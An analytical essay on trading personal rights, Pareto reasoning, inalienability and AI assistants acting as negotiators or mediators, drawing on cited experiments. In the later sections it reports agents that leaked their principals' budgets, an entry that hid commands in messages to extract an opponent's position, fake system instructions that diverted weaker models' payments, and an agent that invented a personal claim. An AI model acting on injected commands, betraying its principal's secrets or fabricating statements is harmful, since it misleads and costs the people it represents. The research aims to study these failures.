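A contract may be acceptable when one person signs it but unacceptable when many do, even if no single signature affects anyone else. Basu credits this distinction to the philosopher Derek Parfit and uses two games to show that such a case is logically possible. In the first, infinitely many people can sign a contract. Everyone's conditions are good if a finite number sign and bad if infinitely many do. One more signature never turns a finite number into an infinite one, so no signer harms anyone. But if every second person signs, conditions are bad for everyone.

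Basu's other game needs only three people, but it assumes that they cannot perceive small differences. Most people cannot tell a cup of coffee with one grain of sugar from a cup with two, or two grains from three, though they can taste the difference when enough grains are added. Their indifference is intransitive, so they may be indifferent between x and y, and between y and z, but still prefer x to z.

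Suppose three workers can each sign a contract to accept some hazard at work in return for extra pay. Each prefers to sign, whatever the others do. Nobody notices a change in general working conditions when one colleague signs, but each notices the difference between neither colleague signing and both signing.

| Who has signed | Change from the row above |
|---|---|
| Nobody | |
| The first worker | The first gains, and the other two notice nothing |
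| The first and second | The second gains, and the other two notice nothing |
| All three | The third gains, and the other two notice nothing |

Each signature is a Pareto improvement, yet all three workers may prefer the first row to the last because the deterioration they notice outweighs the extra pay. In that case, no outcome is Pareto efficient. Until all three have signed, another signature is an improvement, and once they have, they would all prefer that no one had signed.

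Basu considers replacing people's stated preferences with consistent rankings that might underlie them. Under any such rankings, the outcome in which everyone signs is inefficient, which would support the argument that each signature does a little harm that the others fail to notice. But he concedes that this replacement overrules preferences as people themselves perceive them, a problem it shares with Harsanyi's true preferences.

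### A thousand small harms

The same pattern can arise with ordinary, consistent preferences. Suppose 1,000 workers each gain 5 by signing, and each signature makes every other worker 0.01 worse off. Signing leaves a worker 5 better off whatever the others do, so they all sign. Each then loses 9.99 because of the other 999 signatures and ends up 4.99 worse off than if nobody had signed.

This case differs from Basu's because every signature does real harm. The first signer gains 5, but her colleagues together lose 9.99, so a mediator that added up their tiny losses would reject even the first contract. Basu's three-person game has no perceived losses to add up, so the mediator can find the problem only by comparing everyone signing with nobody signing.

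Neeman shows how an employer could break a union by exploiting the small harm each worker does to the others by leaving. In his model, workers earn more when more of them belong to the union, and without it they earn only what the last worker adds to output, which is nothing. Suppose the daily wage is £100 if all 1,000 workers belong, and each departure lowers it by 10p. The employer offers the union wage plus 11p to anyone who promises never to join. Each worker gains 11p and loses 10p by signing, so they all sign. The union wage then falls to zero, and each worker earns 11p a day. The union cannot outbid the employer, because it would have to raise the money from its members, which would make leaving even more attractive.

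Selling votes has a similar effect. If a company offers a small sum for each vote, a voter has reason to refuse only if her vote might decide the result. Neeman proves that when people are even slightly unsure how others will act, the chance that one vote will decide the result shrinks towards zero as the electorate grows. The company can therefore buy an election for very little, even if every voter prefers the other result.

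Coase's reasoning suggests that people affected by a widespread harm could bargain to reduce it, but when there are many of them, each would rather let the others pay. Trading can also make the harm worse. In *Rights, Free Exchange, and Widespread Externalities*, Hammond (1998) considers quotas that limit such a harm. Suppose every household may burn a certain amount of garden waste, and many burn none. If quotas can be sold, a household that burns nothing will sell its quota to one that wants to burn twice as much. Both gain from the trade, but everyone breathes more smoke. A mediator that is good at finding trades would also be good at finding these unused rights.

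### Judging a habit of proposing trades

Basu uses the three workers to distinguish two ways of applying the Pareto principle. Someone who advised each worker separately would tell each to sign, and all three would do so. Someone who had to choose one rule for all three, always to sign or never to sign, would choose never to sign.

The rule against signing prevents some gains. Letting one worker sign would help her and harm nobody else, but the same reasoning would support an exception for a second worker and a third. Basu compares this to the economist Thomas Schelling's account of the rules people make for themselves, in which a person who wants to stay sober needs a fixed limit because one more drink may always seem worth having.

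An assistant used by millions of people is in effect choosing a rule. If it suggests a trade to one tenant because she and her landlord would both gain, it will suggest the same trade to every tenant in similar circumstances. Suppose it proposes £20 off the rent in return for a promise not to report disrepair to the council. One tenant in a large block can accept with hardly any effect on the others, but if nearly all accept, the landlord has little reason to mend the lift. A human mediator who handles a dozen disputes a year can usually judge them one at a time, but the assistant's developer should also ask what would happen if everyone who received the proposal accepted it.

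By that standard, the exchange of house colours is still harmless, since few neighbours have preferences like Alice's and Bob's. But Chapman and Landa (1985), in *Prude, Prostitute, Pimp and Pareto*, argue that middlemen can move a group from an efficient outcome to one that everyone likes less just as easily as they can make the group better off.

### When other people's waivers make refusal look suspicious

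People who waive a right can also make those who refuse look suspicious. *Unraveling Privacy* (Peppet, 2011) describes job applicants who send employers verified records of their criminal history, past addresses or drug tests without being asked. Applicants with good records gain by showing them. Once many have done so, an employer may suspect the rest of hiding something.

Suppose 100 job applicants have records that would score from 1 to 100, one at each score. If nobody discloses their record, the employer treats each applicant as average, at 50.5. Everyone above that has a reason to disclose. Once they do, the average among those who stay silent falls to 25.5, so everyone from 26 to 50 does better by disclosing too. This continues until only the lowest scorer has nothing to gain. Economists call this unraveling. Each disclosure is voluntary and helps the person who makes it, but someone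 who values her privacy can then keep it only by letting the employer assume she has the lowest score.

One reply is that applicants with bad records had no right to benefit from the employer's ignorance. Peppet takes this seriously, since better information can help match people to jobs and set fairer insurance premiums. But it doesn't answer an applicant with a good record who objects to being searched. Peppet also describes a student who learned that another woman was telling employers she wanted no children in the next five years. The student was frustrated because her own silence on the subject would now count against her.

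Laws that stop employers from asking what candidates earned before do not solve the problem, because applicants can still volunteer the information. Agan, Cowgill and Gee (2020) surveyed Americans about these laws in *Do Workers Comply with Salary History Bans?*. A quarter said they always disclosed their pay, 17 percent said they never did, and 58 percent said they did only when asked. Workers were more likely to disclose if others did. In *Salary History and Employer Demand*, a field experiment by the same researchers with hundreds of recruiters and more than 2,000 job applications, employers drew negative conclusions about candidates who did not disclose their pay.

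The 17 percent are evidence that unraveling need not be complete. Peppet notes that disclosure can be costly, that social norms can discourage it, and that silence reveals less when the other side cannot tell whether a person has anything to disclose. If an assistant never tells employers which applicants turned down a request, employers cannot distinguish those applicants from people who never received one. That protects people only while many applicants remain silent, so the assistant should also be slow to suggest disclosure to everyone who would gain by it.

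### Three ways of protecting a right

Sometimes the better protection is to stop people from trading the right at all. *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) distinguishes three rules the law can use to protect what someone is entitled to.

| Rule | Can someone else take the entitlement? | Can the holder sell it? | Who sets the price? |
|---|---|---|---|
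| Property | Only with the holder's agreement | Yes | The parties |
| Liability | Yes, by paying compensation | Yes | A court or other public body |
| Inalienability | No, or only with compensation | No, in some or all circumstances | Nobody sets a sale price |

The same thing can come under all three. A homeowner can refuse to sell to a private buyer, but the government can take the house for a road if it pays compensation, and a sale he agreed to while drunk is invalid. Inalienability can also be partial. Krauss (1998), in *Encyclopedia of Law & Economics*, notes that some jurisdictions let people donate blood or a kidney but not sell either.

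A rights trade assumes a property rule, under which each party may refuse at any price. Calabresi and Melamed explain why the law sometimes prefers a liability rule, which lets a right be taken for a price set by a public body. Suppose 1,000 landowners each value their plot at $8,000, and a town would pay $10 million to turn the whole area into a park. The park is worth $2 million more than the land, but the purchase fails if enough owners hold out for a larger share. A public body can end the deadlock by setting the price, although it may pay too little to someone deeply attached to her home. An assistant that ordered red paint for Alice's house without asking her, then credited her account with fair compensation, would be treating her right as if a liability rule protected it. It should not claim that power when her right includes a veto.

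### The grounds for inalienable rights

Calabresi and Melamed's first reason for forbidding a sale is harm to third parties. If a landowner sells to a polluter, the neighbours suffer, and there may be too many of them to organise a counter-offer. The state could tax the sale by the amount of the damage. But if nobody would pay such a high tax, the state might as well ban the sale and save the expense of calculating the damage.

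They extend this reasoning to "moralisms", such as the distress people feel when they see someone become a slave. This is hard to reconcile with personal rights, because a neighbour's distress at Alice's bargain is itself a nosy preference. If that distress were enough to stop her trading the right to blue, similar distress could stop Lewd from reading his book. Pollution and the loss of a union wage are much firmer grounds for blocking a trade, but almost any deal harms somebody slightly, so someone must still decide how much harm is too much.

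Another reason to make some rights untradable is to protect a person's later self. In 1848, John Stuart Mill opposed very long contracts because people cannot judge their own interests so far ahead, a position that Basu finds rather arbitrary. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argued instead that someone who sells himself into slavery uses his freedom once to give up all later use of it, which defeats the purpose of leaving him free. This is convincing for slavery, but people also bind their later selves when they take out a mortgage or enlist in the army. Mill's argument therefore supports limits on how much of the future someone may sign away rather than a ban on every long promise. Calabresi and Melamed give a related case in which the person chooses the restriction, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast.

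The philosopher Debra Satz objects to markets that undermine people's standing as equals. Votes are the clearest example, because letting rich people buy them would turn economic inequality into political inequality. The legal scholar Margaret Jane Radin worries that putting a price on things closely bound up with a person encourages people to treat one another as objects of trade. The objection to both views is that banning such sales does not make anyone less poor. Radin herself recognised that sellers may need the money badly, so a ban can take away an option without giving them a better one.

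Paternalism is the claim that other people sometimes know better than the right-holder what is good for her. Calabresi and Melamed observe that this claim, unlike the arguments from third-party harm, conflicts with the Pareto principle's premise that people are the best judges of their own welfare. Paternalism is easy to accept for children, but for competent adults it risks letting officials or an assistant's designers substitute their own tastes for the right-holder's. *Non-Renounceable Rights, Paternalism and Autonomy* (2015) argues that only paternalism can justify a right that its holder can never irrevocably give up. If that is correct, the appeal to a later self is less of an alternative to paternalism than liberals have hoped.

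Calabresi and Melamed also warn that any ban on a sale makes some people richer and others poorer, so people who say a ban protects the public or the seller may be hiding an interest in who gains from it.

### Two tests: unions and sexual harassment

In 1917 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld yellow-dog contracts, in which workers promised their employers not to join a union. Congress passed a law against these contracts in 1932 but did not make signing one a crime. The law's current text, the U.S. Code's *Nonenforceability of undertakings in conflict with public policy; "yellow dog" contracts* (2024), bars federal courts from enforcing such a promise.

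The argument from harm to others fits this law well. A worker in Neeman's model understands the contract and is right that signing benefits her, so better information would not change her decision. Nearly all the harm falls on her colleagues. Mill's argument is weaker here, since she can leave the job, and paternalism is unnecessary because she has made no mistake.

However, Neeman concedes that in his basic model the contracts only move money from workers to the employer. Every worker would prefer a ban, but the employer would not, so the Pareto principle alone cannot justify one. He suggests that workers without a union would also invest less in their skills, which would leave less for workers and the employer to share. Basu thinks the large-numbers argument could support the 1932 law if a realistic model shows harm to the workers who care most about joining a union. He leaves the question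 open for today's export-processing zones in developing countries, where some firms demand the same promise, and says the contracts should be allowed there if no such argument succeeds. Someone who thinks workers need a union to deal with an employer as equals can support the ban without such a model.

Basu's other test is a firm that offers excellent pay but openly reserves the right to sexually harass its staff. He argues that if many firms did this, jobs without the clause might get worse, and the people most opposed to harassment would suffer. That may be true, but it makes the practice wrong only because of its effect on workers who refuse the clause, so a single such contract would be acceptable. Satz's concern with equal standing explains better why even one is objectionable. A simpler objection is that harassment is unwelcome conduct. A worker can welcome a particular advance when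 it happens, but signing a waiver on her first day cannot make an advance welcome a year later.

Evidence on pay also weakens the idea that workers are paid fairly for the risk of harassment. Hersch (2018) found that white women in jobs with that risk earned a premium for it, while nonwhite women did not. A liability rule can also set damages too low. *Efficient Deterrence of Workplace Sexual Harassment* uses estimates of the pay premium to value a case at $7.6 million, but federal law caps damages at $300,000 for the largest firms. A firm that treated the cap as a price could buy the right to harass for a small fraction of that value. An assistant should not propose that workers waive their right to be free from harassment, whatever the salary.

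### What a ban on trading costs

Making a right inalienable can leave people with one outcome when they would all prefer another. Mueller (1996), in *Constitutional and Liberal Rights*, argues that this should seldom matter much for constitutional rights. He imagines all members of a community agreeing on which actions their constitution will protect. Such rights can still produce a paradox like Sen's, but if the members choose the actions well, the paradox will be unlikely and any losses from it small.

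This makes sense if the protected actions matter a great deal to the person who takes them and much less to everyone else. Religion is usually like that, and cases in which two people would each give up control of their own to control the other's must be rare. The case for constitutional protection is less obvious for the colour of a house, and the example of Alice and Bob showed how a right over it can go wrong.

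Mueller's conclusion depends on the people who wrote the constitution having chosen well, and real constitutions do not have everyone's agreement. A loss that is small for a community can include a large loss for one person, such as a worker who needs the money from a forbidden contract. An assistant with millions of users will meet some of these unlikely cases. If it refuses to propose trades in votes or religious freedom, it will sometimes turn away people who would have gained from them, but it will avoid teaching everyone else that those rights can be traded.

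## How a go-between can fail or be abused

An assistant that refuses to arrange vote trades can still do harm when it arranges a trade over house colours. For example, it might repeat what Alice told it in confidence, or earn a fee whenever the neighbours sign. The argument's seventh premise, that the mediator is faithful, is meant to exclude such cases.

### Whom the assistant works for

When one assistant serves everyone, as it does for Alice and Bob, it learns both sides' limits, which helps it find deals but also lets it betray either side. If each neighbour has a separate agent, neither agent has divided loyalties, but one may bargain better than the other. Sometimes one party supplies the assistant that everybody uses, as when a landlord's app settles tenants' complaints, or an outside company pays for it.

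LaMontagne's *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets* explains two terms that Shahidi and colleagues use for this choice. A "bowling-shoe" agent comes with the platform, like rented shoes at a bowling alley. It is convenient, but the platform has a strong incentive to make it favour the platform. A "bring-your-own" agent belongs to its user, who can take it from one service to another. But users may not be free to choose. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the AI company Perplexity from using its shopping agent on Amazon, after allegations that it had accessed the site without permission.

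Consumer agents already have wide access to people's affairs. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, reports that OpenAI has opened its Dots agents to subscribers who pay $20 a month. They can browse the web, send email and buy things through whatever accounts the user connects. Parvez (2026), in *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse*, notes that Dots and Meta's rival agent Muse can also read calendars and use logins. Muse also phones insurance companies to haggle, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI，将迎战Meta Muse* (2026), a Chinese news report. An agent with this much access to Alice's life already has most of the information a mediator would want to ask her for.

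### An invented threat

Suppose Alice has the right to play the drums at night but doesn't want to. She tells the assistant that she is about to start. Drumming would leave Bob 10 worse off, so he agrees to pay her 5 to keep quiet.

| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| No deal, as Alice describes it | 0 | −10 |
| No deal, in fact | 0 | 0 |
| The deal | 5 | −5 |

The assistant compares the deal with the situation Alice described and records a gain of 5 for each of them. In fact, the deal only moves money from Bob to Alice, and Bob is 5 worse off than he would have been without it because he has paid for silence he would have had anyway.

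A check for coercion would not catch this, because Alice is entitled to drum. But Bob agreed only because of a lie about what would happen without a deal. He does not prefer the deal to what he would really get without it, so it fails the argument's first premise.

Bob might have doubted the threat if he had heard it from Alice herself, because she would lose sleep by drumming and would have no reason to do it once he had refused to pay. The threat becomes more believable when a neutral assistant asks him, "Alice plans to drum at night. Would you pay 5 for quiet?"

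Leaving money out of the deal does not solve the problem. The exchange of red for yellow gave both neighbours a reason to answer honestly, but only because they knew that without a deal the houses would be blue and green. If Alice pretends she is about to paint her house a colour Bob can't bear, he may give up green just to keep her house blue.

The assistant can make lying harder by asking about people's plans before anyone mentions payment. If it asks Alice what she expects to be doing in the evenings next month, she doesn't yet know that she could be paid to be quiet. When it passes on a claim of hers that it can't confirm, it should tell Bob that the claim comes from Alice and hasn't been checked. It could also refuse to arrange payment for stopping an activity the person has never done. But this would be unfair to someone who has just bought a drum kit and plans to play it, and a determined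 liar could get around the rule by drumming for a few nights first, which would leave Bob even worse off.

An assistant that reads Alice's email may know that she doesn't own any drums. She gave it access for her own purposes, so warning Bob would use her messages against her, but passing on her threat to drum would help her deceive him. The assistant can avoid both by telling Alice that it won't relay a claim about her plans that it has good reason to think is untrue. Bob learns nothing from this, because he doesn't know that she asked. If he later asks whether Alice plans to drum, the assistant should decline to answer, whatever she has told it.

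### Leaked confidences

Now suppose Alice really does drum, she would stop for 3, and Bob would pay up to 8. Any price in between leaves both better off. If Bob's limit leaks to Alice, she can hold out for nearly 8 and take almost the whole gain. The deal still goes through and is a Pareto improvement, so neither the Pareto test nor a count of completed deals would reveal the leak.

An agent can also leak its own principal's secrets to the other side. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) had nine language models bargain over 50 real products, including cars, electronics and homes. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. Buyers had a budget and instructions not to reveal it unless necessary, but many revealed it when the seller asked. Sellers then aimed their offers at that figure, sometimes above the list price, and some buyers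 accepted.

Buyers' budgets also affected their results when they could have kept those budgets private. The average discount was almost nine percentage points smaller at the budget with the worst results than at the one with the best, and buyers with more money generally settled sooner. Bob's agent might likewise give in early if it knows how much quiet is worth to him. He could reduce this risk by telling it which terms it may accept now without revealing his real limit.

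People can instruct agents to extract secrets. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) ran a competition, reported in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, in which 253 people wrote instructions for negotiating agents. The agents then held about 120,000 negotiations over a chair, a tenancy and a job. The entry that won the most for its own side hid commands in its messages that made the other agent reveal its bargaining position. Its opponents rated it among the worst 4 percent of agents to deal with. The overall winner prepared a detailed plan before each negotiation and had safeguards to stop its opponent from reading the plan. It reached agreement 81 percent of the time and still ranked near the top for what it won. All these agents ran on a small model from 2024, and stronger ones may be harder to trick.

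Private sessions are the usual remedy when one mediator serves both sides. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026) describes a program that talks to each person alone before a negotiation. Bergen and Kraus tested it with 38 students, each playing a flatmate in a dispute over chores, quiet hours and guests. Twenty students talked to the program and 18 to a professional mediator, for eight to ten minutes each. The program had no information about what the other flatmates wanted, so it could not reveal their wishes.

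The program writes a report on each person's interests, emotions and likely sticking points for the mediator who will run the joint session, and that report could leak. The program also estimated people's preferences and attitudes with 36 percent less error than the professionals did, so its report might contain things a person never meant to disclose. Each person should approve the report before it leaves the private session. If software looks for a match between two people, it needs only the terms each has released, and it can report a match without revealing how much more either would have conceded.

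Alice and Bob also need a way to check what the assistant did. A complete log would let them do this, but it would also let each read the other's private session. With a better log, Alice could read only her own conversations and everything the assistant told Bob about her.

### Proposals that anchor the bargain

A mediator can keep every secret and still influence the price by being the first to suggest a number. If Alice would stop drumming for 3 and Bob would pay up to 8, both are better off with a price of 4 or 7 than with no deal, but Bob gets most of the gain at 4 and Alice gets most of it at 7. People tend to stay close to the first number they hear, an effect called anchoring.

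Software agents can also be extremely prone to favoring the first offer they receive. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which customers' agents ordered meals or hired contractors by talking to the businesses' agents. The customers' agents had instructions to find the lowest-priced business that met every requirement, but they chose the first proposal they received 60 to 100 percent of the time and rarely chose the third. Replying first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. Even GPT-4.1, the least biased model, chose the first contractor's proposal 60 percent of the time and the third 13 percent.

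The order of businesses in search results made little difference to the strongest models. This suggests that agents can compare options they see together, but take the first acceptable one when options arrive one at a time. A mediator dealing with agents should therefore present several proposals at once, but not too many, because customers did worse when their agents had more search results to consider. Going from three results to a hundred cut customers' total benefit by 44 percent with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, though by only 4 percent with GPT-4o.

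AI mediators also suggest terms often. In Hale and Gratch's staged dispute over a basketball jersey, the AI mediators suggested a trade-off at 38 percent of their opportunities to speak, compared with 7 percent for the human mediators. The AI's suggestions could be very specific, such as a brief apology from the buyer in return for an updated review and a 20 percent store credit. The human mediators' suggestions were vaguer, for example that both sides would have to compromise. A specific suggestion is more useful to people who are stuck, but they may also anchor on it.

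To limit this, the assistant could ask Alice and Bob to write down the terms they would like before it suggests any. When it proposes a price, it should tell them that other prices would also work and give a reason for its choice that they can check, such as "I split the difference between your opening offers."

### Persuasion by the mediator

A mediator can also change how much people care about what they are bargaining over. In Bergen and Kraus's experiment, 36.6 percent of the program's messages contained praise or agreement, compared with 18.9 percent of the professional mediators'. Afterwards, the students who had talked to the program rated the disputed issues 0.20 points more important than before on a five-point scale, while those who had talked to a professional rated them 0.36 points less important. The experiment suggests that a ten-minute conversation can affect the preferences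 a mediator is supposed to take as given, though it did not establish that the praise caused the difference.

Bergen and Kraus then told the program to be less validating and to challenge vague answers, and the share of affirming messages fell to 16.8 percent. This fix is easy to make, but it also means that whoever writes the instructions can increase the flattery again.

Calming people down can also have mixed effects. In Hale and Gratch's experiment, the sellers' negative emotion, which a language model scored from 0 to 1, fell from 0.24 to 0.18 after the AI mediator's messages, while the human mediators had no significant effect. Calming people is welcome in a quarrel about a jersey. But if Bob demands a red house in return for keeping his dog out of Alice's garden, her anger is a sensible response to being wronged, and a mediator that soothes it may make her more likely to accept a bad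 deal.

The Habermas Machine, an earlier system that Tessler and colleagues presented in 2024, aimed more directly at agreement. It helps groups find common ground on social and political issues. According to Bergen and Kraus, it writes candidate statements and ranks them by predicting which ones each member would prefer. This is reasonable when people are looking for a statement they can all endorse. But if a mediator ranked descriptions of a rights trade this way, it would tend to choose the wording most likely to win agreement, which might not best explain what Alice would lose.

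Alice's own assistant could counter this by giving her the strongest reasons to refuse, but that assistant must also be hard to manipulate. Bansal and colleagues let businesses add fake awards, invented customer numbers and scare stories about competitors to their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune, but GPT-4o and two smaller open models sent more money to the businesses that cheated. Commands disguised as system instructions often got those weaker models to send all their payments to the cheating businesses. These tests measured how well businesses could persuade software, and people may fall for different tricks.

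### Rewards for closing deals

Persuasion is more worrying when the mediator profits when people agree. Suppose an assistant could arrange ten trades. In six of them, both parties would gain 2 units of benefit. In the other four, one party would gain 2 and the other would lose 5. An honest mediator would arrange only the first six, for a total benefit of 24. But if the mediator earns a fee for each trade, it can collect two-thirds more in fees by pushing all ten through, which would reduce the parties' total benefit to 12.

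Experiments on mediation can build in the same incentive. Hale and Gratch paid their human mediators a bonus of $1.50 to $3.00 only if the parties reached a deal. They also scored every walkaway as 0 for both sides and every deal as at least 0. Yet a real seller who walks away keeps the customer's money and his own review, which the sellers in the experiment valued on average at about 55 of their 100 points. Training a mediator on such a score would teach it that any agreement is better than none, even one in which Bob pays for a silence he already had.

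In that experiment, parties reached agreement in 53 percent of disputes with an AI mediator, 42 percent with a human one and 46 percent with none. Differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

How often an agent reaches a deal is also a poor measure of how well it serves its principal. In Vaccaro and colleagues' competition, agents with friendlier instructions reached more deals but gained less from each one. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, GPT-3.5 as a seller closed more sales than average but at thin margins, and GPT-4.1 earned about 13 times as much profit.

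LaMontagne describes a customer whose AI agent finds her an insurance policy at a price she likes. She can't tell whether the agent found the best offer or had a reason to promote sponsored ones. A mediator should therefore tell both parties who pays it, whether the payment depends on their agreeing, and which terms would benefit the payer. Disclosure alone is weak protection, because people may not know how to correct for a bias even when they know about it. Paying the mediator the same amount whether or not the parties agree removes its incentive to push for a deal. The operator could also ask people a month later whether they would make the same deal again, and judge the mediator by their answers.

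### Unequal agents

When each neighbour has a separate agent, the one with the weaker agent may get a worse deal. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models traded on behalf of 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office. Claude briefly interviewed each person about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then negotiated without consulting anyone. In the version of the market where people exchanged the actual goods, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

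Every agent in that version ran on Claude Opus 4.5. In two parallel versions, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. Opus sold one broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect, so people with Haiku could not make up the difference that way.

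People hardly noticed the difference between Opus and Haiku. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated the fairness of Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed version and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku got them.

Zhu and colleagues found a similar gap between other models. Buyers with a weaker model paid 1 to 2 percent more than when both sides used DeepSeek-R1, a strong model for its time. Sellers with a weaker model earned 9.5 percent less on average and 14 percent less in the worst case. Some weak models also broke clear instructions. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, exceeded its buyer's budget in almost 12 percent of cases.

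Because people who get worse terms don't notice, a system that relies on complaints will miss the problem. It would be better to rerun the negotiation with the agents swapped, as Anthropic did in effect by varying which model represented people. If Alice gets much better terms when Bob's agent represents her, the original terms depended more on the agents than on the people. This is easy to do with software, provided that nothing takes effect until Alice and Bob have seen the results. They could also agree to use the same model or return to a shared mediator, but a shared mediator would again have divided loyalties.

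An agent can also misrepresent an honest principal by making things up. During Project Deal, one employee's agent offered a free day with her dog. An agent discussing the offer apologised for a slow reply, claiming it had been busy moving into a new place. Anthropic suspects that the model was imitating a person online. The mistake was harmless, and the day with the dog went ahead. But Alice's agent could invent a drum kit in the same way, and Bob might then pay in response to a threat that nobody had made. He needs to be able to ask Alice directly whether a claim is true before he pays.

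### From goods to rights

Most of these experiments were about goods and prices. A few came closer to rights.

| Experiment | What people or agents negotiated over | Connection to a rights trade |
|---|---|---|
| Bergen and Kraus | Chores, quiet hours and guests | Close in subject, but people only prepared to negotiate |
| Hale and Gratch | A refund, two reviews and an apology | The seller could grant a refund if the buyer took down a review |
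| Vaccaro and colleagues | A chair, a tenancy and a job | A tenancy involves rights, but the agents played for points |
| Anthropic | Employees' belongings | One owner let a colleague take her dog out for a day |
| Zhu and colleagues | Cars, electronics and homes | None |
| Bansal and colleagues | Meals and contractors' services | None |

None of these studies tested whether people give up an important protection on bad terms. In the scored negotiations, the researchers also set what each side would get without a deal, so nobody could gain by making the other's fallback worse. The case against invented threats therefore rests on the arithmetic and what we know about lying in negotiations, not on a trial with AI mediators.

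The kinds of failure probably carry over to trades of rights better than the size of the losses does. An agent that reveals a budget when asked could just as easily reveal how badly Bob wants quiet. But a 2 percent loss on a car is little guide to what Alice might lose by giving up a right. Car buyers can compare an offer with the list price, and some agents still paid more than that. The freedom to drum at night has no list price, so Alice would find it even harder than Anthropic's employees did to tell that she had done badly.

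### When one partner controls the other

The remedies so far assume that both parties can speak freely to the assistant. Suppose Carol and Dan live together and share an assistant that Dan set up. He knows the password and reads the chat history. The assistant records an agreement in which Carol stops seeing her friends during the week and Dan stops checking her phone. Both have confirmed that they want it.

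Dan had no right to check Carol's phone, so, like Bob with his dog, he gives up nothing he was entitled to. But Carol can't safely say so. She may tell the assistant that she prefers the deal because she expects Dan to read her answer, or because he is standing next to her. Every message then supports the deal, so an assistant that relies on stated preferences will describe it as a gain for both.

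Some of the earlier remedies would make things worse for Carol. If Dan could read a log of everything the assistant said to her about him, he would learn that she had asked for advice. A private session would give her a false sense of safety if he could open it afterwards. A consumer agent with access to her email and calendar could help him check whether she is keeping the agreement.

Professional standards already call for family mediators to see each person alone and ask about abuse. An assistant can't be sure that anyone is alone, so it should be cautious about agreements between partners that restrict one person's friends, money, movements or phone. If it declines to arrange one, it should tell both partners that it doesn't handle agreements of this kind, so that Dan has no cause to blame Carol. She would be much safer with an agent on an account and a device that Dan can't reach, or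 with a human adviser. If the shared assistant can't keep a conversation from him, it should tell her so before she confides in it.

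## When an assistant should propose a rights trade

Alice and Bob might be grateful if the assistant suggested a trade, but a suggestion could put Carol in danger. The argument for rights trades covers only deals that meet all seven of its premises, and an assistant usually has to decide whether to speak before it knows whether the premises hold. How much it needs to know first depends on what it is about to do.

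### From passing on an offer to pressing for one

An assistant can involve itself in a possible trade to six different degrees.

| Degree | What the assistant might tell Alice | What comes from the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Passing on an offer | "Bob will paint his house yellow if you paint yours red." | Only the delivery |
| Answering a question | "Yes, you could agree to that for one repainting." | Facts about something she raised |
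| Mentioning a possibility | "You and Bob could each agree to change colour." | The idea of a trade |
| Proposing terms | "Would you paint your house red if Bob painted his yellow?" | The idea and the terms |
| Recommending | "I think you should accept." | A judgement about her interests |
| Pressing | "Bob won't wait for ever. Are you sure?" | Pressure |

Further down the table, the assistant is responsible for more of the deal, but it doesn't always do more harm. If Dan demands that Carol stop seeing her friends, passing on his demand does more damage than proposing an exchange of paint colours.

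Alice can turn down a trade that the assistant proposes, but she would lose that choice if it ordered the red paint itself. Even a proposal, though, changes her situation before she answers it.

Proposing a rights trade makes the right negotiable. A flatmate whose brother visits every Sunday has never had to think about what she would accept to keep him away. Once the assistant asks, she could get something in return for giving up his visits, and letting him come means turning down an offer.

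A proposal can also reveal what the other party wants. Suppose Bob thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that Alice cares about the colour of his house. If the assistant proposes the exchange only when it has good evidence that she does, the proposal will make him nearly certain that she cares.

Proposing a trade also reveals who refuses it. The assistant can limit this by asking both neighbours privately and reporting only a match. Alice then learns nothing about Bob if she says no, but if she says yes and no deal follows, she knows that he refused. The assistant could make this less certain by asking Bob only half the time. If he were equally likely to accept or refuse, there would then be a one-in-three chance that he had refused when no deal followed. But this would also prevent half the deals that both neighbours wanted.

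### The cost of saying nothing

An assistant can also harm people by staying silent, though the harm goes unnoticed. Alice and Bob don't speak, so if the assistant doesn't propose the exchange, they may live for years beside colours they hate, even though each would have accepted it at once. If Alice later learned that the assistant had known this, she could reasonably complain that it had let her down.

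Whether an assistant should propose a trade depends roughly on the chance p that both people would welcome the proposal, their combined gain G if they do, and their combined harm c if they don't. Proposing does more good than harm on average if pG is greater than (1 − p)c, which means that p must exceed c/(G + c). For the two houses, G is 2. If an unwelcome proposal causes only a little awkwardness, a harm of 0.2, the assistant should ask whenever p is above about 9 percent. If it could lead to a harm of 100, p would have to be above 98 percent.

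This calculation adds up gains and losses across people, so it could never justify taking Alice's right without asking her. It is a better guide to whether the assistant should ask, because Alice keeps her right even if she doesn't welcome a question about paint.

### Four positions on proposing

On the contractual view, the assistant should propose every trade that would benefit all the parties. The best argument for this view is that the parties are the right people to judge. An assistant that hides a deal it finds distasteful puts its own taste, or its designers', above theirs. Alice may think an exchange of colours is petty, but she can decide that for herself. The weakness of this view is that the assistant can only infer a mutual gain from messages and claims that may be mistaken or dishonest, and asking the parties about a trade can itself do harm.

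The assistant could instead propose a trade only on request. A request is evidence that a person sees the right as something to bargain over, and waiting for one keeps the assistant from searching through people's lives for things they might sell. However, people who don't know a trade is possible won't ask for one, and those who are used to negotiating will ask more often. There may also be a request from only one of the parties. If Bob asks for help getting Alice to paint her house red, she still gets a question she didn't invite. People could make standing requests, such as "tell me about deals over noise, but never about what I read".

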